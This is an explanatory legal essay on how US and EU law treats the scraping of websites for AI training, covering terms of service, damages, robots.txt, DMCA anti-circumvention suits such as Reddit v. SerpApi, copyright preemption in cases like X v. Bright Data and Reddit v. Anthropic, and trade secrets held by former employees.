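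Meta lost because of the wording of its terms, which a company can change. Facebook's terms now forbid automated collection whether or not the person is logged in. That helps Meta against a scraper with an account, but a scraper that never opened one still hasn't agreed to the new terms. Reddit is relying on its user agreement in its case against Anthropic. That agreement is also worded to cover every visitor, including bots, but Reddit must still show that the visitor accepted it.

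### Proving what the breach cost

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the wronged party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. So if the restaurant firm wins on every earlier step, it must still show that it would have been better off financially if the developer had never scraped its site.

Serving 50,000 pages to a bot might cost the firm $5. Losing visitors is more serious. Suppose the site had 200,000 visits a month and earned $5 in advertising per thousand visits, or $1,000 a month. After the developer launches its assistant, visits fall to 80,000 and income falls to $400. To recover the lost $600 a month, the firm must prove that people left because of this assistant, rather than a rival's assistant or a change to a search engine. It must also show that the assistant could not have given the same answers without the copied pages.

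Atkinson lists many ways scraping can hurt a site. For example, bots don't subscribe, buy merchandise, look at advertisements or become fans of the writer. But the site loses a subscription only if the scraping, or a product built with it, keeps away a person who would have subscribed.

When YouTube creators sued ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for scraping their videos, ByteDance argued that they had not shown a loss. The suit concerned a federal statute rather than a contract, but the problem of proof is much the same. In its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026), ByteDance said that the creators had lost no views, because it would never have played millions of clips through YouTube's player and downloading a video did not prevent anyone else from watching it. It also said that the creators had shown no market for licensing these videos to AI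 developers, and that a claim for a lost licence fee needs objective evidence of what the licence was worth.

Reddit can answer that last objection better than most, because Google already pays it for a licence. A small site that has never sold a training licence has no such price to cite. The $500,000 in hiQ's case also helps little, because the parties agreed on that figure and no court measured LinkedIn's loss.

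A company can try to avoid the problem by setting the damages in its terms in advance. X's terms, for example, set them at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses beyond its daily limit. US courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, rather than a penalty. The clause binds only people who accepted the terms.

Because financial loss is so hard to prove, a court order to stop scraping may be worth more than a claim for damages. Such an order is most useful to a site whose value lies in new material, such as a forum or a news service. The restaurant firm's list changes slowly, so the developer may already have everything it wants by the time a judge orders it to stop.

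### What robots.txt and other barriers add

Website owners can also give bots instructions in robots.txt, a plain text file that names bots and lists the pages each should avoid. The file follows a voluntary convention from 1994 and does not block bots that ignore it.

A robots.txt file has little legal force in the United States. On December 15, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented the publisher's robots.txt file. He dismissed it because robots.txt does not control access, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, describes the ruling as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

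A robots.txt file can still be evidence that a company knew its bot was unwelcome. Atkinson argues that a company whose bot encounters a robots.txt block should assume that the site's terms also forbid scraping, and should check them. Ropes & Gray mentions scholars who go further and argue that the file could sometimes create a contract by itself. That seems doubtful, because the file typically contains only bot names and page addresses. Robots.txt may matter more in the European Union, as a way for rightsholders to opt out of automated analysis.

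Robots.txt is also a poor guide to what website owners want. To block an individual bot, an owner has to know its name, and AI companies introduce new bots. Atkinson reports that nearly twice as many sites block OpenAI's GPTBot as block CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages. OpenAI could respect every block on GPTBot and still download many of the same pages from Common Crawl. Terms of service are usually stricter than robots.txt. Atkinson cites a study of C4, a common training dataset, which found that terms restricted crawling for 45% of it in 2024, while robots.txt fully restricted about 5%.

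Barriers that stop bots have more legal effect than those that don't. A login page is the most useful, because a site can require every account holder to accept its terms, and because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about public pages does not extend to pages behind a password. An IP block, which refuses requests from particular internet addresses, creates no contract, but a scraper that keeps changing addresses to avoid it will struggle to claim it thought scraping was allowed. If the scraping damages or slows the site's servers, the owner may also sue for trespass to chattels, a claim for interference with someone's goods.

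### The ban on circumventing access controls

Getting past a barrier that protects copyrighted work may be unlawful even for someone who never agreed to any terms. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to such work, and supplying tools to do so. Other measures let people see a work but stop them copying it. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that the law bans supplying tools to defeat these copy controls but does not ban using those tools. Scrapers therefore argue that whatever they got past was only a copy control, or no control at all.

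Reddit used section 1201 against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. According to Reddit, they took its posts from Google's search results without having to visit Reddit. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, a system that tests visitors' browsers and shows CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for bots. SerpApi's tool allegedly got through by imitating human visitors, and Perplexity allegedly used it to collect extracts for its answers. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) reports Reddit's claim that it published a test post only Google's crawler could see, and that the post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) also alleges that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after Reddit told it to stop.

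On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA case go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so he did not find that either company had broken the law. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains his reasoning in detail.

The defendants' best argument was that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human may read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors. The comparison favors Reddit, because the lock admits only residents, while SearchGuard admits any human. Still, SearchGuard controls whether automated scrapers get in, and the statute doesn't require a measure to keep everyone out.

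Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) also argued that Reddit had no authority over a system that Google runs. Reddit's *Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replied that a copyright holder need not design or operate the system. Engelmayer agreed that a broad authorisation is enough, and found a plausible one in Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google. He also rejected the argument that only copyright owners may sue, because the statute gives a claim to "any person injured". Reddit owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts by its staff, but this part of the ruling matters more to platforms that host other people's work, because it could give them a claim over users' posts that they could not bring under copyright law itself.

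Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying. A claim that SerpApi had supplied a tool for defeating copy controls also failed, because SearchGuard limits who can reach the content but not what they do with it afterwards.

Eleven days earlier, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same barrier, SearchGuard. The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* explains that section 1201 protects only barriers around copyrighted works, while SearchGuard mostly guards links and facts. Gonzalez Rogers ended the case for results that contain nothing copyrighted. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that she let Google try again for results with a copyrighted component.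 Google had said it held licences for such material but had not described their terms. Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, and Engelmayer relied on that difference.

In the suit against ByteDance, Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, and two other plaintiffs allege that the company downloaded more than 100 million YouTube clips to train AI video models such as MagicVideo. YouTube's protections include a "rolling cipher", which scrambles part of a video file's address so that a player must decode it before fetching the file. ByteDance replied that these protections only restrict downloading, since anyone can watch the videos for free. It also argued that YouTube, not the creators, controls the protections, and that any losses came from using the videos in training, not from bypassing the protections.

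On October 2, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the creators' case against ByteDance. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Creators have also got past this stage against Apple and the video company Runway, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

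Circumvention claims have advantages for plaintiffs. ByteDance's lawyers complained that the creators had named no registered work and had not sued for infringement, which could deprive ByteDance of a fair use defence. Courts disagree on whether circumvention must be linked to infringement, and Engelmayer left the question open. Damages are also easier to claim than in contract, because someone who proves a violation can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving the size of the loss. If a court counted each of 100 million clips as one act, the minimum would be $20 billion. A court might well count differently, but the risk of such an award gives a company a strong reason to settle.

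Treating every CAPTCHA as an access control risks letting a website that shows its pages to the public forbid even copying that would be fair use. The requirement that the work be copyrighted prevents this only for pages of pure fact. Most pages contain a few original sentences, and Engelmayer thought that even search extracts could be long enough for copyright to protect.

### Four scrapers of the restaurant website

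Suppose four AI developers want the restaurant firm's facts and reviews. The firm's terms now forbid using bots to copy material for AI training, whether or not the visitor is logged in.

Alder opens an account, accepts the terms by ticking a box, and sends its bot through the site. The terms bind Alder and cover the facts about the bathroom doors as well as the reviews, because people can agree not to copy facts. Logging out first would not help Alder, because the terms also cover scraping while logged out. The firm should be able to prove every part of its contract claim except damage, where it will have trouble showing more than a small loss. It may also have to show that copyright law does not displace its claim.

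Birch never opens an account, and its bot copies the public pages in one night. The only link to the terms is in small grey type in the footer. Most courts would probably find that Birch did not agree to the terms. Under Atkinson's argument, the terms bind Birch if its bot copied the terms page, but courts have yet to adopt that theory. If the firm writes to Birch and Birch sends the bot again the next month, the firm has a much better claim over the second visit.

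Cedar copies extracts from a search engine's results instead of visiting the site, using software that defeats the CAPTCHAs. Cedar has no contract with the restaurant firm. It may have broken the search engine's terms, but the firm normally cannot enforce a contract between two other companies. The firm has no section 1201 claim over the facts. For the reviews, it would have to show that the search engine's barrier operates with the firm's authority. Reddit could point to a negotiated agreement with Google, whereas the restaurant firm has only allowed the search engine to list its pages. Cedar may therefore escape a claim that Perplexity still has to defend.

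Dogwood buys the finished dataset from Alder. Alder's promise does not bind Dogwood, so Dogwood has broken no agreement with the firm. It could be liable for interfering with Alder's contract if it knew about the terms and had paid Alder to break them, but a buyer who buys the data only after the scraping did not cause the breach. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity similarly argued that Reddit could not sue it for merely buying scraped data. Engelmayer let the claim proceed because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the queries itself. Dogwood would face the same difficulty if it had chosen the websites and operated Alder's tool. If it only bought the data, it still risks a copyright claim when it copies the reviews for training, but it can use the facts about the bathroom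 doors even if Alder had promised never to collect them.

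## When copyright law overrides a contract

Alder, the AI developer that accepted the restaurant firm's terms and then copied its site, broke a valid contract. The firm could still lose in court because state law governs contracts in the United States, and federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that duplicate or conflict with it.

Without preemption, a company could use a contract to give itself something close to a copyright. Copyright law leaves facts free for everyone, permits fair use of what it does protect, and gives the rights in a post to the user who wrote it. If a platform's terms forbade visitors to copy anything on the site, and courts always enforced those terms, the platform could stop people from copying facts that nobody owns, making fair use of protected material, or copying posts that belong to its users. Unlike a copyright, this control would never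 expire.

People often agree to give up legal rights. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement gives up the right to discuss certain things, and courts usually enforce the agreement. It isn't obvious why a promise not to copy a list of restaurants should be different. US courts have taken three approaches to deciding whether copyright law overrides such a promise.

### The two-part test in section 301

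As Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains, section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the material at issue falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Those are mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work.

The subject matter of copyright is broader than what copyright protects. After *Feist*, nobody owns the listings in a telephone directory, but courts generally treat the directory as copyright subject matter because it is a compilation, a kind of work the Act covers. If they didn't, a state could ban the copying of phone listings and undo the ruling.

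Courts decide whether a right is equivalent by looking for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove besides copying that changes the nature of the claim. Suppose a state made it unlawful to knowingly copy a restaurant guide. The plaintiff would have to prove knowledge, which copyright infringement doesn't require, but the claim would still be about copying, so section 301 would displace it. A trade secret claim usually survives, because the plaintiff must prove that someone broke a confidence or used other improper means.

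To win a contract claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a promise, which a copyright claim doesn't require. Courts disagree about whether this extra element is enough to keep copyright law from overriding the contract when the defendant promised only not to copy.

### A promise about phone listings

ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on disc, charging consumers about $150 and businesses more. The consumer licence allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a consumer copy and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged.

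In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled for ProCD even though it assumed that the company had no copyright in the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only the people who make it, so someone who found one of ProCD's discs in the street could copy the listings freely. He concluded, in a passage quoted by the law firm Skadden, that "a simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to any exclusive right in copyright. He also thought the licence was good for consumers, because if ProCD could not stop people from reselling the cheap version, it would have to charge everyone the same price, which many households would not pay.

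Easterbrook declined to say that every contract escapes preemption, but many courts have since treated a promise as enough to avoid it. The law professor Guy Rub notes in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that decisions in the Ninth Circuit tend to follow this approach. That helps platforms, since many of them are based in California.

### A promise about song lyrics

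Genius runs a website where users transcribe song lyrics. Songwriters and music publishers own the lyrics, and Genius displays them under licence. The site's terms forbid visitors to copy the lyrics for commercial use. When Genius suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in some songs so that they spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Genius said it then found the same pattern in Google's results. Google said it had licensed the lyrics from another company.

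The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled against Genius in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). It held that Genius's contract claim was not different enough from a copyright claim, because Genius was complaining about the copying of lyrics. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

Genius and ProCD both put work into gathering material they did not own, and both relied on a promise to stop a rival from copying it. Easterbrook's argument was more convincing for a disc in a box, because most people had never bought one and so had promised nothing. If a website's terms claim to bind everyone who looks at a page, fewer people are outside the contract. Dogwood was still outside it, because it bought the restaurant data from Alder without visiting the site and never accepted the terms. It could not have avoided a copyright that way. A site's terms are therefore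 weaker than a copyright even if courts enforce them against every visitor.

### X v. Bright Data and the private copyright

X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts and for selling tools that let others do so. X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent, and X claimed they bound anyone who viewed the site. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case on May 9, 2024.

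Alsup accepted that Bright Data knew about the terms, which was enough to bind it. He relied instead on conflict preemption, under which federal law displaces a state-law claim that obstructs what Congress intended, even if the claim contains an extra element. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit believes this was the first time a court had used conflict preemption to dismiss a contract claim in favour of copyright law.

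Alsup borrowed his method from *In re Jackson* (2020), in which the rapper 50 Cent sued another rapper for using his voice and stage name on a mixtape. A court using this method asks how far the claim interferes with copyright policy, and whether it serves some substantial interest that copyright law does not. Alsup found that X's ban on scraping interfered with copyright in three ways:

- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Copyright law does not let someone with such a licence exclude others, but X was using its terms to do so.
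- The ban covered all scraping, including copying that would be fair use.
- The ban also covered material that copyright leaves free, such as likes, user names and short comments.

Alsup then asked whether X had an interest that copyright law did not already cover. Protecting users' privacy might have counted, but he found that X would let anyone copy the posts "so long as it gets paid". He concluded that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

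Rub welcomes the ruling because he thinks Alsup was right to ask whether a contract undermines copyright policy, which comparing the formal elements of two claims doesn't answer. He also points out that the ruling is much harder for platforms to escape than their earlier defeats. Rewording the terms won't help a platform if federal law overrides the ban itself. After Meta lost to Bright Data in January 2024, it could simply rewrite its terms. Two months later, X lost to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used scraped posts in critical reports about the platform. One reason was that X could not have foreseen the loss of advertisers when the parties made the contract, and a platform could try to fix that by adding a warning to its terms.

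Alsup's point about fair use is the most far-reaching, because almost every ban on scraping forbids some fair use, but it is also the easiest to attack. Rub acknowledges that critics may say Alsup treats fair use as a right, when it is usually only a defence to infringement. Alsup's argument would also apply to the restaurant firm's contract with the hospital, which forbade machine learning whether or not it was fair use. But Alsup suggested that he might enforce a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies.

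The better reason to treat X's terms differently is that they are a standard form that X says binds hundreds of millions of people. At that scale, a ban on copying works much like a law, and visitors to the site can't negotiate an exception. The hospital, by contrast, could have refused the clause or asked for a lower price, and the contract left everyone else free to use the same facts.

Alsup relied on the Ninth Circuit's warning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". But Rub notes that LinkedIn eventually won that dispute by enforcing its user agreement. No other judge has to follow Alsup's ruling, and Rub doubted that it would be the final ruling even in X's own case.

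Alsup also dismissed X's claims about access to its servers, because X had not shown that the scraping impaired the servers. In November 2024 he let the case continue by allowing X to file new claims with more detail about the burden on its servers, but he did not revive its claims over the copying and sale of posts.

### What Reddit says Anthropic did

Reddit faces the same difficulty as X because its users own their posts. When Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on June 4, 2025, it therefore based its case on how Anthropic had obtained the posts and what Reddit had promised its users.

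Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Anthropic's researchers, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The researchers used Reddit comments to teach a model which of two replies people would prefer. Their software paired comment threads and labelled the thread whose last comment had more votes as the better one. They prepared about 1.1 million such pairs and named more than fifty Reddit communities as having the best data.

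In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive complained in public, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had blocked its crawler from Reddit since mid-May. Reddit alleges that its logs show Anthropic's bots visiting more than 100,000 times in the months that followed. It brought five claims:

- **Breach of contract.** Anthropic accepted the user agreement each time its bots visited, and then broke the agreement's bans on scraping and commercial use.
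- **Unjust enrichment.** Anthropic took without payment what Google and OpenAI had paid to license. This is a fallback in case the contract claim fails.
- **Trespass to chattels.** The bots used up capacity on Reddit's servers.
- **Tortious interference with contract.** Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its promises to users about their privacy.
- **Unfair competition.** Anthropic broke a California statute through the conduct above and by falsely saying that it had stopped scraping.

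The interference claim depends on what happens when users delete their posts. Reddit's licensees must connect to a system that notifies them of each deletion so they can delete their own copies. Anthropic has no licence and does not use the system. Someone who describes an illness on Reddit and later deletes the post cannot be sure that Anthropic has deleted it too.

### The fight over which court should decide

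On July 3, 2025, Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court. It argued that Reddit's contract, unjust enrichment and interference claims, and parts of its unfair competition claim, were not "qualitatively different" from copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). After unsuccessful mediation in August, Reddit asked the federal judge to send the case back to state court.

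Anthropic argued that Reddit's state-law claims were in substance a complaint about copying. One intellectual property lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove. Reddit also could not bring copyright claims over its users' posts.

Reddit replied that whether Anthropic may steal books from a bookshop is a different question from whether it may train on books it obtained lawfully. This is a fair distinction, and Alsup drew a similar one when he ruled that Anthropic could train on books but could not keep a pirated library. But Reddit's analogy assumes that Anthropic took the posts unlawfully, which Reddit has to prove. Unlike a bookshop, Reddit sends free copies of public posts to anyone who requests them.

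Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order signed on March 28, 2026, and entered two days later. She found that Reddit's posts probably come within the subject matter of copyright, which favoured Anthropic, but that every claim had an extra element. She thought the user agreement went beyond a ban on copying because, as Loeb & Loeb report, it restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's technical systems. The interference claim was about users' privacy. For unjust enrichment, she relied on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026).

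Four months later, in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, Judge Engelmayer took a different view of bypassing safeguards. The suit included no contract claim. He dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, holding that they were still complaints about copying even if the copying involved getting past a barrier, Loeb & Loeb report. He let a conspiracy claim continue because it concerned an agreement to circumvent the barrier.

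Engelmayer's reasoning seems stronger for unjust enrichment. If Anthropic gained anything from Reddit's posts, the gain came from copying and using them, regardless of how its bots accessed them. Reddit also alleges in its complaint that Anthropic made a false statement about scraping, but that statement didn't create the value Reddit wants to recover.

### Why the remand order does not decide the case

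Thompson wrote in her order that the two companies were "contractually bound" by the user agreement and that Anthropic had knowingly disrupted Reddit's relationships with its users. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, these statements rest on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, so they are not findings on the merits. Anthropic's lawyer told Thompson that the contract was only "an allegation of a bargain".

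The order decided where the case would be heard. A defendant cannot usually move a state case to federal court just because it has a federal defence. Anthropic had to show complete preemption, a rare situation in which federal law replaces a state claim so thoroughly that courts treat the claim as federal from the start. Federal judges must also resolve any doubt in favour of sending the case back to state court. Reddit could therefore win the motion even if Anthropic had a good preemption defence.

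Reddit itself relied on this distinction in its motion, arguing that a conflict between state and federal law can be a defence but never a reason to move a case to federal court. Alsup had dismissed X's claims because of such a conflict, so Thompson's order leaves Anthropic free to use Alsup's argument in state court.

Anthropic soon raised preemption again, in a demurrer filed in June 2026. A demurrer asks a court to dismiss a complaint even if all the facts in it are true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that Reddit was enforcing rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with," those in the Copyright Act. That wording covers both section 301 and conflict preemption. Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts to support its claims.

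Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, 2026, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (Daily Journal, 2026). He seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026).

Privacy is Reddit's best answer to Alsup's reasoning, because X had shown no interest beyond being paid. Reddit also sells access to its users' posts, but it requires buyers to delete what users delete. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason for a court to order Anthropic to remove deleted posts from its datasets, but a much weaker reason to make Anthropic pay for posts that users have left up. Reddit's claim for lost licensing revenue looks a lot like X's.

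Rijo reports that at the March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with Thompson that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. This may help Reddit show that Anthropic broke the agreement. But it could also help Anthropic's preemption defence, because an agreement that lets bots visit seems to be more about copying than access.

### "No scraping to train AI" under the three approaches

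Suppose a platform's terms say only "no scraping to train AI", and a developer accepts the terms and then breaks them. The table shows how a US court would probably treat the platform's contract claim, depending on what the platform complains about.

| Complaint | Following *ProCD* | Following *ML Genius* | Following *X v. Bright Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copied users' posts | Enforceable | Probably not enforceable | Not enforceable, unless the clause protects something like privacy |
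| The developer copied bare facts | Enforceable | Probably not enforceable | Probably not enforceable in standard terms |
| The developer's bots slowed the servers | Enforceable | Enforceable | Enforceable |

For users' posts, the platform's best argument under *ML Genius* is that the clause restricts training, which is not one of the exclusive rights copyright grants. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1993, when it held that copyright law did not override a claim for breaking a promise not to use licensed software to process other companies' data. The developer would reply that training on a post requires copying it first. A court that treated Genius's contract claim as a copyright claim might well agree with the developer.

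Copyright law can stop a platform from enforcing a promise about bare facts, such as opening hours, even though the platform has no copyright in them. Congress deliberately left facts free for anyone to use, and a ban that covered every visitor would undo that choice. The restaurant firm's claim against Alder over its facts about bathroom doors would succeed under *ProCD* but could fail under the other two approaches. Its contract with the hospital should be less likely to be overridden, especially under Alsup's approach.

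The platform's complaint about its servers is separate from copyright, because a bot that sends ten million requests in an hour can slow a site whatever it copies. The platform still has to prove harm, which may be difficult for Reddit. Even if all 100,000 alleged visits had come within three months, they would average about 1,100 a day, on a site with more than 100 million daily users. Reddit pays for content delivery by volume, so each visit costs it money, but the total is probably tiny.

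A platform would do better to write separate clauses that limit how fast bots may request pages, require developers to honour deletions, and forbid training. If a court refused to enforce the ban on training, the other two might survive. Skadden suggests that companies also consider stating that their terms do not prohibit uses the law otherwise permits. That might answer Alsup's objection about fair use, but it would also permit any training that is fair use.

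### Contracts and opt-outs in the European Union

An EU court faced with the restaurant firm's facts could reach the opposite result from Alsup. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared budget airlines' fares and earned a commission on bookings. It used software to collect flight data from Ryanair's website, although it had ticked a box accepting terms that banned this. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the EU's database right protected Ryanair's data.

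PR Aviation then relied on the 1996 database directive, which limits what contracts can forbid. For example, the maker of a protected database cannot use a contract to stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of it. PR Aviation argued that these limits applied to Ryanair's terms. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the limits apply only to databases that the directive protects, so Ryanair could set whatever terms national law allowed.

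A company with an unprotected database can therefore impose stricter terms than a company with a protected one. The court did not find this absurd, because the owner of a protected database has rights against everyone and doesn't need a contract to enforce them. Ryanair had rights only against people who accepted its terms. This reasoning is close to Easterbrook's in *ProCD*. The Court of Justice treated Ryanair's lack of ownership as a reason not to restrict its contract, whereas Alsup treated X's lack of ownership as a reason not to enforce its terms.

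The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception that allows text and data mining, or automated analysis, of protected material, but owners can object to AI training by reserving their works from it. A valid reservation applies even to developers that have no contract with the owner. It does not apply to research organisations and museums that mine data for scientific research, and a contract cannot stop them from doing so either.

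For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. The directive's preamble mentions a website's terms as one way to do this, but it is unclear whether an ordinary sentence in those terms is enough. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. The picture came from a stock agency whose terms banned automated downloads in plain English. A Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION in December 2025. It did not accept that such a sentence was machine-readable in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. A court might decide differently about a download today, because language models can now read a website's terms.

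Only a rightsholder can make a reservation, so a platform with a non-exclusive licence may need its users' authority to reserve rights in their posts. The restaurant firm would not need this authority for its reviews, because its own staff wrote them. If the firm were based in the EU, it could add a machine-readable reservation for the reviews, and the reservation would apply even to Birch, which never accepted the firm's terms. If the firm had invested enough in its list to qualify for the database right, it could reserve that too. Otherwise it would have to rely on its contract with Alder to protect the facts about the bathroom doors.

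## Confidential records and what former employees know

The lift repair company's file of breakdowns consists mostly of facts, which copyright does not cover. The company never published the file, so it can still protect those facts under trade secret law. A trade secret claim lasts as long as the facts stay secret, and it can apply to people who never signed an agreement. The restaurant firm has no such claim over its list of bathroom doors because it put the list on a public website.

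AI companies now often sue over trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and to how little other legal protection AI technology has.

### What a company must prove

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and nearly every state has a similar law. A company suing under the Act must first show that it has a trade secret. Others in the trade must not generally know the information or be able to work it out easily by lawful means. A file of ten years of breakdowns across 4,000 lifts can therefore be secret as a whole even if some of its entries are not. Anyone in a hotel lobby can see that the lift has stopped, but nobody could compile the whole file that way.

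The information must also be valuable because it is secret. A rival with the breakdown file could predict which parts will fail and price its maintenance contracts accordingly. The staff parking plan may be just as secret, but no rival would gain anything from it. Finally, the company must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as requiring passwords and promises of confidentiality. If it had emailed the file to every customer without asking them to keep it confidential, it would probably have lost its claim.

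The company must then show misappropriation. *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists three forms: acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means; disclosing it without the owner's consent; and using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy. They do not include discovering the secret independently or taking apart a product bought in a shop, which is one difficulty for AI developers who say distillation steals their secrets.

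A trade secret right is stronger than a contract right but weaker than a property right. When the repair company's customer sold its copy of the file to an AI developer, the company had a contract claim only against the customer. Under trade secret law, it can also sue the developer if the developer knew or should have known that the customer had promised to keep the file private. The same rule could apply to someone who downloaded the files that Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen from Mercor. But once a leaked file has spread widely, it is no longer secret, and a stranger who finds it later may generally use the facts in it. The company can still sue whoever leaked the file, but that person may not be able to pay for the loss.

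### What employment agreements add

Employees owe their employer some duty of confidence even if they sign nothing. A written confidentiality agreement makes the duty easier to prove and is evidence that the company took reasonable measures to keep its information secret. It can also cover information that is private but not valuable enough to be a trade secret.

Courts may refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that covers too much. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trading firm's agreement defined confidential information to include anything "usable in" the business of trading securities. A California appeals court held that this would in effect bar the former employee, Richard Brown, from ever working in his field again. California law bans agreements that stop people from competing with a former employer, so the court refused to enforce the confidentiality terms.

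In an invention-assignment agreement, an employee agrees in advance that whatever they create for the job belongs to the employer. AI Productivity notes that most employment contracts contain such a clause. The clause adds little for a salaried analyst's report, since copyright law already gives the employer what its staff write as part of their work. It matters more for inventions, and for freelancers, who usually keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it away. Owning an analyst's spreadsheets does not give the employer ownership of the analyst's ability to make more.

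### Where skill ends and a secret begins

An employee who changes jobs takes along much knowledge that the old employer paid for. Courts let people use the general skill and knowledge of their trade wherever they go, even if they learned it all at one company, but not information particular to that company.

*Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960) shows how far some courts have taken this. Greenberg, the chief chemist at a maker of cleaning products, left for a company that then began to make the same products with formulas he had developed in his old job. The trial judge found that the formulas were trade secrets and ordered him to stop. Pennsylvania's highest court reversed the order because Greenberg had developed the formulas with his own skill, not learned them from his employer, and had signed no agreement restricting their use. With a signed agreement, the employer would have had a much better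 case.

Former employees who use information that belongs to the company cannot defend themselves by saying they remembered it. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), insurance agents had approached their former firm's clients, partly by using client details they remembered. Washington State's highest court held that it made no difference whether they took the details on paper or remembered them.

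The main reason for protecting general skill is that people cannot leave it behind. If an employer owned everything its accountants had learned, an experienced accountant could only work for that firm or start again in another trade. Employers can fairly object that they paid for the training and for the mistakes the employee learned from. But they also benefited from the employee's work, and they can pay people to stay. That answer is convincing for anything a competing employer might have taught, but less convincing for the result of an expensive experiment that only one company ran. Suppose an AI developer spends $20 million finding out that a training method does not work. Courts can treat that result as a trade secret, but it is hard to see how an engineer who knows it could avoid using it, short of repeating the failure at the next company.

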